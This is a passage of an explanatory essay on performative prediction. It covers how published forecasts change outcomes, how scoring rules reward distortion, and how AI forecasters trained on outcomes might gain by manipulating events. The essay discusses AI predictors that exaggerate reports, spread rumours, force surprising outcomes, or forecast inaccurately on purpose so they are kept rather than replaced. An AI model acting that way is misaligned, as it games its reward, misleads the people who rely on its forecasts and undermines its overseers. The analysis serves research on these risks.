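| Influence slope | Best report | Event's probability | Expected Brier score |
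|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.239 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.238 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The log score gives almost the same answer at a slope of 0.2. At a slope of 0.5, the best report is only about 82%, because the log score's penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. The ferry is then late 71% of the time.

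### The general result

The same algebra works however the event responds to the forecast. Setting the derivative of the expected Brier score to zero gives

*q* − *f* = slope × (*q* − ½).

If the best report is strictly between 0 and 100%, its error is the slope times its distance from 50%, so the error is zero only if the slope at that point is zero or the report is 50%. If the best report is 0 or 100%, the error can be smaller than that product. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this result for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule and any number of outcomes. If the event's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that the best-scoring report is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

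Under the Brier score, the error on a yes-or-no question is at most half the slope, because no report is more than 50 points from 50%. At a slope of 0.2, the error is at most 10 points. It reaches that limit when the self-consistent forecast is 87.5%, because the best report is then 100% and the event happens 90% of the time.

In their simulations of yes-or-no questions, the largest errors match this bound up to a slope of 0.5 and then fall. At a slope of 0.8, the best report on the ferry is still 100%, but the ferry is now late 92% of the time. The error is 8 points, compared with 20 at a slope of 0.5, even though the forecaster has moved the event by 32 points instead of 20. A forecaster with a lot of influence can therefore look more accurate than one with less.

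Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random response functions. After dropping 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, they found an average distance of 0.10 between the best report and the true probabilities, which is about what a forecaster gets by overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7. The middle half of the runs fell between 0.04 and 0.14. The strength of the influence explained only part of the differences (correlation 0.31), and the location of the self-consistent forecast mattered more. The simulations indicate how large the distortion is for a given influence, but not how much influence forecasters have, because random functions are a poor guide to how readers respond to real forecasts. They also assume a forecaster that knows how the event responds and maximises its score.

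### Several right answers, or none

So far there has been one honest answer. When the slope is below 1 everywhere, there is always exactly one self-consistent forecast, but when it rises above 1 there can be several. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, and the chance of a run after a forecast of *q* is

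*f* = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of those forecasts matches the probability it brings about. An honest AI still has to choose one, and its choice determines whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that makes survival likely.

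Under the Brier score, the best report is that a run is certain, which beats all three of the others. The formula then puts the chance of a run at 94.6%, for an expected score of 0.054. Under the log score, the best forecast is about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely. Neither score counts the harm of a bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues invented the formula for illustration, and a bank with calmer depositors would give different numbers.

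Medicine has similar cases. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which includes some patients who have had stem-cell transplants. Without ECMO, their survival may get worse. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, nobody will notice, because none of them receive it.

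Suppose that such a patient has an 8% chance of surviving without ECMO and a 40% chance with it. The doctors withhold the machine if the model forecasts 8% and use it if the model forecasts 40%, so either forecast would be right. The expected Brier score is 0.07 for the first forecast and 0.24 for the second, so a model trained to minimise the score would do much better by forecasting that the patient will probably die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of harm, which checking a model's accuracy would not reveal.

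For some questions, any forecast will be wrong once it is published. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example that fits its discussion of Covid-19 forecasts. If the forecast chance of a surge in cases is above 50%, the government intervenes and the true chance falls to 25%. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and the true chance is 80%.

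The best Brier score available in this example is 0.25, which the forecaster gets by announcing exactly 50%. The government then does nothing, and there is an 80% chance of a surge. Announcing slightly more than 50% would have triggered the intervention and cut that chance to 25%, for practically the same score, so the scoring rule gives the forecaster almost no incentive to prevent a surge.

This seems to contradict Perdomo (2025), who proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them. But he uses a different standard of accuracy. Roughly, forecasts count as accurate if statistical tests can't tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn with the forecast probabilities. Forecasts in the Covid example can pass a simple test of this kind. Suppose a forecaster announces 50% in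 45% of many such epidemics and 50.1% in the rest. Surges then follow about half the time, so the forecasts are right on average. But the government is now choosing roughly at random whether to intervene, which fits Perdomo's second finding, that such accurate predictions are often undesirable.

Chan models a milder case, in which a forecast becomes less true the more confident it is, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the candidate would have an 80% chance without any forecast, announcing 80% cuts it to 69% by his formula. The forecast that stays accurate once announced is about 73%, but the one with the best expected Brier score is about 68%. A forecaster scored this way would understate the favourite's chances, because a higher forecast would make the race less predictable.

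### Forecasts that seem to have changed events

Bettors usually profit from trading on an event and seldom from announcing an opinion about it, so the betting cases are poor evidence about reach. Published forecasts provide better evidence, and *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* collects reported examples. Days before the 2016 US presidential election, FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win had been a factor in sending the letter. His position was like that of the minister deciding on the bank rescue, though nobody can know whether he would have held the letter back if the race had looked closer.

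In the summer of 2014, one projection put Ebola cases at 1.4 million by early 2015. It turned out to be far too high, and a later account credited it with triggering the international response that helped to prevent the worst. The projection assumed no further intervention, so in a sense it was never wrong, because its readers made that assumption false by intervening.

In a smaller case, a pollster that nobody could trace published a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Debbie Stabenow, a sitting senator from Michigan. On the prediction market PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before ending the day at 70. Kid Rock shared the poll and soon afterwards said he would take a "hard look" at running. According to the same collection, share prices also sometimes rise on rumours that the investor Warren Buffett is buying. When the predicted event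 is a market price, a respected opinion can come true if just a few people buy because of it.

None of these cases includes a measured slope. Measuring one requires similar events under different forecasts, which a single election like the one in 2016 can't provide. A harbour office with hundreds of sailings could do it by posting its forecasts for a random half of them and comparing the outcomes of the two halves. As far as the reports show, these forecasters also weren't earning a score that improved when an event became easier to predict. Their cases support the premise that a forecast can change an event, but they don't show what a scored forecaster would do with that power.

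*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured one step in this chain, the effect of AI forecasts on human ones. It used 179 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and see the crowd's combined estimate. All were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts before the launch with those from February 2023 onwards, and checked whether they had moved towards forecasts he got from language models. They had, but mostly because the crowd was moving towards what happened. After he allowed for that, the crowd moved 0.2 points towards the models' forecasts for each 10 points of difference between its earlier forecast and theirs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +0.7.

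That is close to no influence, but Spiro calculates that his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he found. This sort of use was also still new in the three months after the launch, and the crowd had little reason to defer, since its Brier score of 0.084 was far better than the 0.161 of the best language model he tested. People who know less about a question than Metaculus forecasters do might defer much more.

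### One voice among many

A critic could accept the mathematics and still say that it hardly matters, because no single forecaster moves events much. Readers see polls, prices, experts and rival forecasts, and each has a slope near zero. Oesterheld and colleagues make this objection precise with a model of a prediction market. Each trader submits one forecast and earns a proper score on it, while the public sees the average forecast, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. Under the Brier score, a trader's error is their weight × the slope × the distance of their forecast from 50%.

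Suppose the public forecast has a slope of 0.5 and the self-consistent forecast is 60%, as in the last row of the table. A lone forecaster reports 100%, and the event's probability becomes 80%. Two forecasters with equal weight each report 70%, and the probability is 65%. With five, each reports 62.5% and the probability is 61.3%. With a hundred, each reports 60.1%. Competition quickly removes most of the distortion, which is a good reason to worry less about forecasts in a busy market. But the model is simple, with a single round and no private information, and Oesterheld and colleagues say it is unclear what happens when traders forecast repeatedly.

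They also note an exception for large traders. Suppose one AI model supplies 60% of the weight, because sixty of the hundred forecasters just pass on its answer, and the other forty think for themselves. By the same formulas, the model scores best by reporting about 69%, and the event's probability rises to 63%. The forty independent forecasters correctly report close to 63%, but the published average is 67%, which is too high. Counting all hundred forecasters as competitors would badly overstate the competition, since sixty of them give the same model's answer.

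How close the world is to this depends on how many people consult the same model and how many of them act on its answer. Spiro writes that by 2024 people were widely using language models for analysis and forecasting in fields such as finance and policy. That use gives a model reach only if people act on its forecasts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bank and leaves their savings where they are does not add to the forecast's effect on the bank.

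The influence of AI forecasts would also be concentrated if different companies' models gave the same answers. On 568 resolved questions, Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, and he cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The 0.77 figure probably overstates the models' similarity, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures were calculated the same way.

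Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, avoid this problem by comparing the forecasts directly. On 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave closely matching probabilities. Grok 4 and an open model that the team had trained further on forecasting questions differed more from the rest. The team then looked for the best way to combine five forecasts, on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro out of the best combination lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could replace it, while leaving out Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7.

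The sample is small. Some of the agreement may also come from the models reading the same documents, because Aitchison and colleagues gave them a fixed prompt with evidence gathered beforehand for each question. Models that searched for themselves might differ more, or might find the same news stories. Still, someone who asked GPT-5 and then checked with Gemini would probably have learned little from the second answer.

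Similar models together influence the event as much as one model with their combined weight would, but they don't have the same incentive to use that influence. Suppose five companies' models each have a fifth of the weight and are scored separately. Each model's own influence is small, so its best report is 62.5%, even if all five always agree. If the five are copies of one model, and a single training signal covers all their answers, the best joint report is 100%.

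Models that agree can change an event even when nobody has an incentive to change it. All three of Spiro's models leaned towards yes, by 7 to 14 points on average. If five similar models gave the ferry a 71% chance of being late because they shared a bias of 11 points, and the slope was 0.5, its actual chance of being late would rise from 60% to 65.5%. The bias would then look like 5.5 points instead of 11.

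An incentive to exploit reach also requires that the forecasts people act on are the ones being scored. Tournament forecasts are scored, though few people may read them. A general chatbot may have millions of readers, but its developer doesn't normally check each answer about, say, a bank against what later happened to the bank. Forecasts are both widely read and scored if a company puts a forecasting model into a popular product and keeps training it on the outcomes of its live forecasts.

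## Stake: a bettor's position and a predictor's score

A company that does both gives its model something to gain from changing events. The formula that turns outcomes into a reward determines which result benefits the model and by how much. A bettor's stake is the number of one-dollar contracts he holds, while a predictor's stake is the difference that the outcome makes to its score. As a result, a bettor and a predictor can gain from manipulating the same event in opposite directions.

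### What limits a bettor's position

A bettor can hold only as many contracts as he can pay for and other people will sell him. To win $95,000 by buying at 5 cents, he needs 100,000 contracts. They cost him $5,000, and other traders must put up the $95,000. Most markets attract far less money than that. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (ACDC, 2026), a report by a group that studies corruption, gives the median amount traded in a settled Polymarket market as $5,817 and the average as $108,866. Even these figures may be too high. *Polymarket volume inflated by 'artificial' activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) describes research showing that wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, significantly inflated the platform's volume.

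Many events that would be easy to change are worth little to a bettor because hardly anyone is betting against him. A predictor's score isn't limited in this way, since a question about a village fête can count for as much as one about a presidential election.

### A forecast as a position

Suppose the 7:00 ferry has a 5% chance of being cancelled on Friday, and a predictor reports 5%. The predictor's log score will be −0.05 if the ferry sails and −3.00 if it doesn't. It therefore scores 2.94 higher if the ferry sails, so it benefits from the same outcome as someone who has bet against a cancellation. A forecast of 50% earns the same score either way, so it creates no stake.

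Subtracting the market's score from the predictor's can reverse which outcome gives the predictor the better score. Suppose the predictor forecasts a 10% chance of cancellation while the contract trades at 5 cents. Its log score is 2.20 higher if the ferry sails. Subtracting the market's log score gives the predictor +0.69 if the ferry is cancelled and −0.05 if it sails, so a cancellation now gives it the better score. Its position then resembles that of a bettor who bought the contract because they thought 5 cents was too cheap.

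### Changing the event before reporting

A predictor that can influence the ferry before it reports has more choice. Suppose the true probability and the market price are both 5%, and the predictor can make either result 99% certain. If it leaves the ferry alone and reports 5%, its expected log score is

0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 = −0.199.

If it secures one of the results and gives that result 99%, it expects

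0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01 = −0.056.

The second figure is the same for a cancellation and a sailing, so a predictor that maximises this score would bring about whichever is easier. That is usually the likelier result, because its probability has to rise by only 4 points instead of 94. The ferry could be an exception, since one false report of a fault might keep it in port, while making a sailing nearly certain means dealing with storms, broken pumps and sick crew.

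The predictor's advantage is its score minus the score that the market's 5% would have earned. If the predictor has made a cancellation 99% certain, the market's expected score is −2.97, so the advantage is 2.91. If it has made the sailing 99% certain, the market's expected score is −0.08 and the advantage is only 0.02. The table also includes a bettor who spends $100 at the market price. It ignores fees and any effect of his purchase on the price.

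| | Leave the ferry alone | Make a cancellation 99% certain | Make the sailing 99% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit on a $100 bet | $0 | $1,880 | $4 |
| Expected log score alone | −0.199 | −0.056 | −0.056 |
| Expected log score minus the market's | 0 | 2.91 | 0.02 |

The bettor and the baseline-relative predictor both gain far more from the surprise. Subtracting the market's score doesn't change the best report for a forecaster who can't affect the event, because the market's expected score is the same whatever the forecaster reports. But a forecaster who can change the event can also change the market's score. Only 0.14 of the 2.91 gain comes from the predictor's own improvement, and the rest comes from making the market wrong.

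If the market price is *m* and the predictor moves the event's probability to *f* and reports it truthfully, its expected advantage over the market under the Brier score is (*f* − *m*)². Small shifts therefore gain the predictor very little. Moving the chance of cancellation from 5% to 7% would give the bettor 1/47 of what he would gain by moving it to 99%, but it would give the predictor only about 1/2,200 of its gain from the larger shift.

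### When the forecast is the only influence

The comparison changes for a predictor that can do nothing except publish. Suppose the market price *m* is also the self-consistent forecast, and a published forecast *q* moves the event with a slope of *s*, so that the probability becomes *m* + *s*(*q* − *m*). The expected advantage over the market in Brier score is then

(2*s* − 1)(*q* − *m*)².

At any slope below one half, this is negative unless *q* equals *m*, so the honest report is best. In the ferry example with a slope of 0.2, a predictor that posts 30% instead of 5% doubles the chance of a cancellation to 10% and still scores worse than the market. If the predictor were judged only on its own Brier score, it would do best by posting 0%, which lowers the chance of a cancellation to 4%.

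When the slope is above one half, the baseline-relative predictor does best by reporting 0% or 100%, whichever is further from the price. If it honestly disagrees with the market, it gains by exaggerating the disagreement even at a low slope. For example, with a price of 5%, a self-consistent forecast of 10% and a slope of 0.2, its best report is 11.7%.

A baseline-relative reward therefore suits a predictor that only publishes forecasts and has modest reach, but it is the more dangerous of the two rewards for a forecasting agent that can bring about outcomes in other ways.

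### Tournaments, trading agents and training rewards

Some forecasting tournaments already use a relative Brier score, meaning the forecaster's score minus the crowd's. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) calculate in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that if the crowd gives an event a 5% chance, a forecaster who knows it won't happen and reports 0% beats the crowd by 0.00125. Good forecasters beat the crowd by an average of 0.05 or more, so answering this question would lower their average. By the same formula, a forecaster who reports 100% and is right beats the crowd by 0.45, or 361 times as much.

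They also mention ways to gain without influencing the event, such as opening puppet accounts that make bad forecasts or feeding rivals false information. Suppose a rumour raised the price of the cancellation contract from 5 to 50 cents. A predictor that kept reporting 5% would then expect an advantage of 0.49 in log score, about twenty times what it would gain by securing the sailing. Unlike a trader who pushes up a price, an agent that spreads a rumour doesn't have to pay for contracts.

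A leaderboard has a similar effect even if each model receives an ordinary Brier score. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared language models on 144 prediction-market questions from September 2026, and three of them scored 0.217, 0.218 and 0.220. Suppose every model gave one event a 10% chance, but one model could raise the chance to 99% and report that. Its expected score on that question would fall to 0.01 and its rivals' would rise to 0.80. It would gain 0.0055 on them in the average over all 144 questions, which is more than the gap between the first and third of the three models above. The models in *ForecastGym* could not have done this, because they read recorded evidence after the events were over.

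AI agents that trade in betting markets have the same stake in outcomes as human bettors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave each of six language models $10,000 of real money to trade with and instructed them to maximise profit. They argue that profit is a stricter test than accuracy, because a model earns it by being "correct exactly where the crowd was wrong". Outcome manipulation also pays best in those cases. They say that nobody can game the results. This is plausible for their agents, which could only trade, search the web and take notes. But the markets included streaming rankings and political statements, and people have already interfered with events of both kinds. If the agents had been able to post messages or run code, their profits might have reflected their influence on events as well as their ability to predict them.

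Training rewards vary in the same way. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes models rewarded with the negative of their Brier score. It also describes FutureWorld, a system in which a model searches for evidence on open questions and receives its reward once the answers are known, so its score depends on events still to come. *Trading-R1* (2025) rewards a model's stock calls according to the stock's return minus the market's return over the same period. A stock's price already reflects what traders expect, so this reward favours surprises, though its designers limit the reward for very large moves.

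*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trains a model to match the prices of heavily traded prediction markets instead of the final outcomes, because a single outcome depends partly on luck. The model's score therefore depends on the price. It can't change past prices, but if it were scored on live ones, it would gain from manipulating them. It would gain from changing the event itself only if traders noticed.

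### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) anticipated the difference between the two kinds of stake. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* summarises it as the story of a forecasting system that is built to be as accurate as possible and ends up interfering with the world. One fear in the story is that the system will nudge the world towards whatever is easiest to forecast, which could even be permanent oppression, "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

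The story raises the opposite worry about prediction markets. A trader who can change an outcome should bet on something unlikely and then make it happen. He might flood the streets with jelly beans, or bet against his own company and ruin it. The summary calls such markets "markets for entropy", meaning uncertainty.

The ferry table supports both fears, but the split between predictors and traders isn't exact. A predictor rewarded for how much it beats a market price belongs with the traders. A trader who already holds "no" contracts bought at 95 cents gains from the likely result, though only 5 cents per contract.

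The risk that a predictor will make the world dull and predictable also depends on who chooses the questions. A predictor gains from a reliable ferry only while people keep asking about it, and people who write forecasting questions tend to drop the easy ones. Tao and colleagues, for example, left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%. If question writers keep replacing settled questions with uncertain ones, the predictor has to interfere again each time to keep its gain. The risk is greater for a system that answers the same questions every year, such as how many patients will miss their appointments.

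There are also far fewer examples of people pushing events towards predictability. The collection of real-life examples has only one clear case: states imposed permanent surnames partly because people with fixed names were easier to tax and conscript, although nobody was scoring the officials' forecasts. The collection includes a request for more examples. People have rarely been rewarded for plain accuracy while also having the power to change the event, so cases of rigged bets are fairly good evidence about predictors scored relative to a baseline but little evidence about predictors given an absolute score.

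People sometimes exploit a score when they can. Replication Markets, a contest in which participants forecast whether scientific findings would hold up when repeated, paid some prizes before the repeat studies were done, judging the early forecasts partly by comparing them with other participants' forecasts. In the eighth round, the organisers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys. They reported that it did less damage than they had feared. The attackers had found the other forecasts easier to influence than the results of the repeat studies, so this was closer to settlement tampering than to outcome manipulation.

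### How large a predictor's stake is

A single question can matter much more under the log score, whose penalties have no limit, than under the Brier score. The advantage from causing an event also grows much faster under the log score as the event becomes less likely. If a predictor makes an event 99% likely, its log score beats the market's by 2.91 when the market gave the event a 5% chance and by 6.78 when the market gave it a 0.1% chance. Under the Brier score, the advantage rises only from 0.88 to 0.98. A developer who rewards a model for beating the market in log score therefore gives it the strongest incentive to cause the least expected events.

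On the other hand, a predictor usually answers many questions, and each one makes up a small part of its average, whereas a deckhand can bet all his savings on the one sailing he can delay. If a predictor answers 10,000 questions and can force a surprise on only one of them, the 2.91 raises its average by about 0.0003. Influence would matter more to its score if the same method, such as writing to whoever makes the decision, worked on many questions. Training is also more likely to reinforce a method that works repeatedly than one that works once.

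An extra dollar matters less to most people the more money they have, so a bettor who has made a million dollars has less reason to risk prison for another million. But a 0.01 improvement on the last question counts as much toward a predictor's average score as the same improvement on the first. A bettor who loses everything also has to stop, while a predictor with a terrible record can still gain or lose just as much on the next question.

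However, the absolute size of a score matters little, because multiplying every score by a thousand would leave the best strategy unchanged. The incentive to interfere depends on how the gain compares with the losses. The deckhand compares his winnings with a $500 bribe and the loss of his job, while a score-maximising predictor counts only losses that lower its score. If a developer deducts nothing for sending messages, such a predictor would send them for a gain of 0.0007 as readily as for a gain of 2.91. In practice, agents work with a limited number of steps, so influencing the outcome leaves less time for research. But a small stake is a weak safeguard when interference takes few steps and carries little penalty.

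A predictor could have much more at stake in being kept or replaced than in any single score. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruits its professional "superforecasters" from the top 2% of the people on its open platform, according to Sempere and Lawsen. For someone just below that line, one lucky surprise could matter far more than the points it earns. An AI developer who keeps the best of several models creates a similar threshold. In Demski's story, the learning algorithm keeps the predictor because its information is useful, so the predictor can be somewhat inaccurate on purpose and still be kept, as long as its usefulness outweighs the inaccuracy. A system with a stake in being kept would gain from anything that made it look useful, including forecasts that flattered its users. Whether training produces systems that pursue their own survival, or even their score, is a separate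 question.

### AI agents in the markets today

Prediction markets are still growing quickly. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, attributes most of the growth on Kalshi and Polymarket to sports. It is harder to say how much of the trading AI agents do. *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans*, an analysis by 0xinsider, a company that tracks Polymarket accounts, attributes $16.6 billion of volume to 880 bot accounts and $19.6 billion to 9,702 human accounts. By that count, 8% of the accounts do 46% of the trading. The analysis covers only accounts that have traded in at least ten markets, and the company has to infer which of them are automated. The bots it counts may also include simple scripts that don't use an AI model.

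Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed nearly 12,000 accounts over six weeks in May and June 2026. It found that 11% made at least 1,000 trades, and that the typical account in this group lost around $140. According to 0xinsider, two thirds of the bots had made a profit, compared with 45% of the human accounts. Pew did not try to identify bots, and its busy accounts overlap only partly with them, because a person can make 1,000 trades and a bot can trade rarely.

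Language models have mostly lost money when researchers have tested them directly. Zhang and colleagues' six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi from January to March 2026. On Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets, they lost 1.1% on average over the last four weeks. Newer models haven't clearly done better. Tao and colleagues tested a rule that bets $1 whenever a model's forecast differs from the price by more than five points. All four models they ranked lost money when they sold at the next observation, two days later. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the prices and make its own trades, it made no significant profit. The market price was also more accurate than any model's forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.176 shortly before the events, against 0.208 for the best model.

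When a system is scored only on its gain over the market, poor forecasting makes influencing outcomes relatively more attractive. Across all of Tao and colleagues' observations, Gemini's Brier score was worse than the market's by an average of 0.028. Making a single 5% event nearly certain would gain 0.88, enough to cancel that shortfall on about thirty questions. If such a system forecasts honestly, it can expect to lose to the market, or at best to match it by copying the market price. This could change if models overtake the market. Tao and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to public information that the models' searches missed, and better search tools could reduce those errors.

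### The owner's stake

When a trading agent makes $1,880 on the ferry, the money goes to the account's owner, who also decides how large the agent's positions are. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster the same and changed only the rules for choosing markets, sizing bets and limiting risk, and the results improved materially in a modest sample. Depending on such rules, the same forecast can lead to a stake of $50 or $50,000. Zhang and colleagues let each agent spend up to 15% of its account on one market. Under that limit, an agent with a $10,000 account can spend $1,500, which buys a stake of $30,000 at a price of 5 cents.

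A predictor's owner can have a stake that conflicts with the predictor's score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) observes that experts often care which decision their forecasts lead to, so paying them only for accuracy may not keep them honest. Suppose a company supplies the harbour's cancellation forecast and holds 100,000 contracts on a cancellation. The honest forecast is 5% and the slope is 0.2. If the company publishes 30% instead, the chance of a cancellation rises to 10%, which adds $5,000 to the expected payout. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.05 to 0.13. A model that maximised its score would never report 30%, but its owner can change the forecast after the model produces it.

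A company that sells forecasts without trading on them gains most when its forecasts beat the market, because customers can see the market price for free and have little reason to pay for a forecast that repeats it. This is true even if the company trained its model on an absolute score. Correctly predicting one 5% event may bring in more customers than correctly predicting a hundred likely ones.

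Neither owner needs a model with its own motive. Someone who wants the ferry to stay in port can tell an agent to write to the crew, and the agent only has to follow instructions. The betting cases apply directly to these owners because they are people with money at stake, and AI makes it easier for them to influence the outcome.

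## Whether training on outcomes creates a motive to change them

A predictor might also change an event without being told to, as the deckhand did, though it need not want a good score the way he wanted money. Whether training on outcomes leads a predictor to change them depends partly on which behaviour the training could have rewarded and partly on how it behaves in situations the training didn't cover.

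### What a score does to a model

Developers usually train forecasters on outcomes by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose a model answers the question about the 7:00 ferry four times, forecasting a 20, 30, 40 and 50% chance of a late departure. If the ferry is late, the 50% answer gets the best Brier score, so the program makes the reasoning and forecast in that answer more likely and those in the 20% answer less likely. If the ferry leaves on time, the program does the opposite.

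The best of the four forecasts for a single sailing may just have been lucky, but luck evens out over many sailings. If 30% of sailings are late, the 30% forecast beats its group's average score by 0.015 per sailing. The 20% and 40% forecasts beat it by 0.005 and the 50% forecast falls short by 0.025, so training gradually moves the model towards 30%.

The reward only adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and after training there is often no score. A motive to change events would have to result from these adjustments or have been in the model already.

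### Training on resolved questions

Researchers have mostly trained forecasters on resolved questions, because the answers are available immediately. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date when the market was still open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. In a further run, they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

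Training on events that are already over can't reward a model for influencing them, but it can accidentally reward it for finding out the answer. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it would start to learn the outcomes.

That shortcut is easier to find when the model can search the web. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search up to three times per question. The agent had to forecast as if it were still 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. To keep later news from reaching it, they blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after that point and had another AI model check the rest.

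Training cut the agent's searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question and raised the share of attempts that ended in a forecast from 79% to almost 100%. The reward explains the increase in forecasts. An attempt without a forecast earned 0.55, while a forecast of 50% earned 0.75 whatever happened. Training reinforced the attempts that ended in a forecast, so we can explain the increase without assuming that the agent wanted the extra 0.20.

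A training method can also teach a model something that the scoring rule doesn't reward. Standard GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average and divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores, so small and large differences lead to adjustments of similar size. Suppose an event has a 95% chance, and the model forecasts 95% in one attempt and 100% in another. The 100% forecast scores slightly better 19 times out of 20 and much worse the other time. Under the Brier score, the one large loss outweighs the 19 small gains. After the division, each case counts the same, so training favors the 100% forecast.

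When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO, 39% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale. For example, it gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would mention Ukraine at least 20 times at a press conference that day. Without GRPO's division step, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-sentence.

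### How well these forecasters do

Training on outcomes makes language models modestly better at forecasting. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares this training with a different kind of reward, in which a second AI model graded the forecaster's searching and reasoning against a checklist without knowing the outcomes. The table gives Brier scores, which are comparable only within a row because each row uses different questions.

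| | Reward in training | Trained model | Best general model tested | Market or human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 1,265 questions | Outcomes | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues, 265 questions | Outcomes | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |
| Chai and colleagues, 126 questions | Graded reasoning | 0.147 | 0.153 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.134 |

Each trained model did better than larger general models, but none did better than the crowd. Afifi and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks, because forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.250, slightly better than their model. They had hidden the market price from it and left out questions that were nearly settled according to the market price. When the models were given the price, they scored from 0.186 to 0.215, about as good as the market or somewhat worse.

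Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting one contract on every test question. Their model made $52 on bets that cost $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all the profit came from markets priced between 40 and 60 cents.

Mantic, a forecasting company, trained a larger open model on about 10,000 resolved questions and described the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, whose training service it used. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on the 100-point scale that Aitchison and colleagues used, which put it slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The gain was only 3 points when Mantic supplied no research for the questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports better accuracy and calibration after training on events that had since resolved.

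Mantic had already beaten the community forecast and most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting tournament, using general models that it had not trained to forecast. A developer can therefore get much of the forecasting skill it wants without rewarding a model for outcomes.

Outcomes are also a noisy signal of how well a forecaster reasoned. Chai and colleagues checked 150 attempts at 30 live questions by hand and found that attempts with faulty reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as those without. A reward based only on the outcome is the same whether a correct forecast came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess, and it would be the same if the forecaster had changed the event.

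### Training on live questions

When a model is trained on questions about events that haven't happened yet, its forecast could in principle earn a reward by changing the event. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on such questions for eight days. Each evening, a model received up to 500 questions whose answers were due the next day. It had to search the web at least once before answering, and it answered each question four times. The next evening, the system collected the outcomes, calculated the rewards and updated the model. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved, and after training some of the models did better than GPT-5.4 with web search on certain days.

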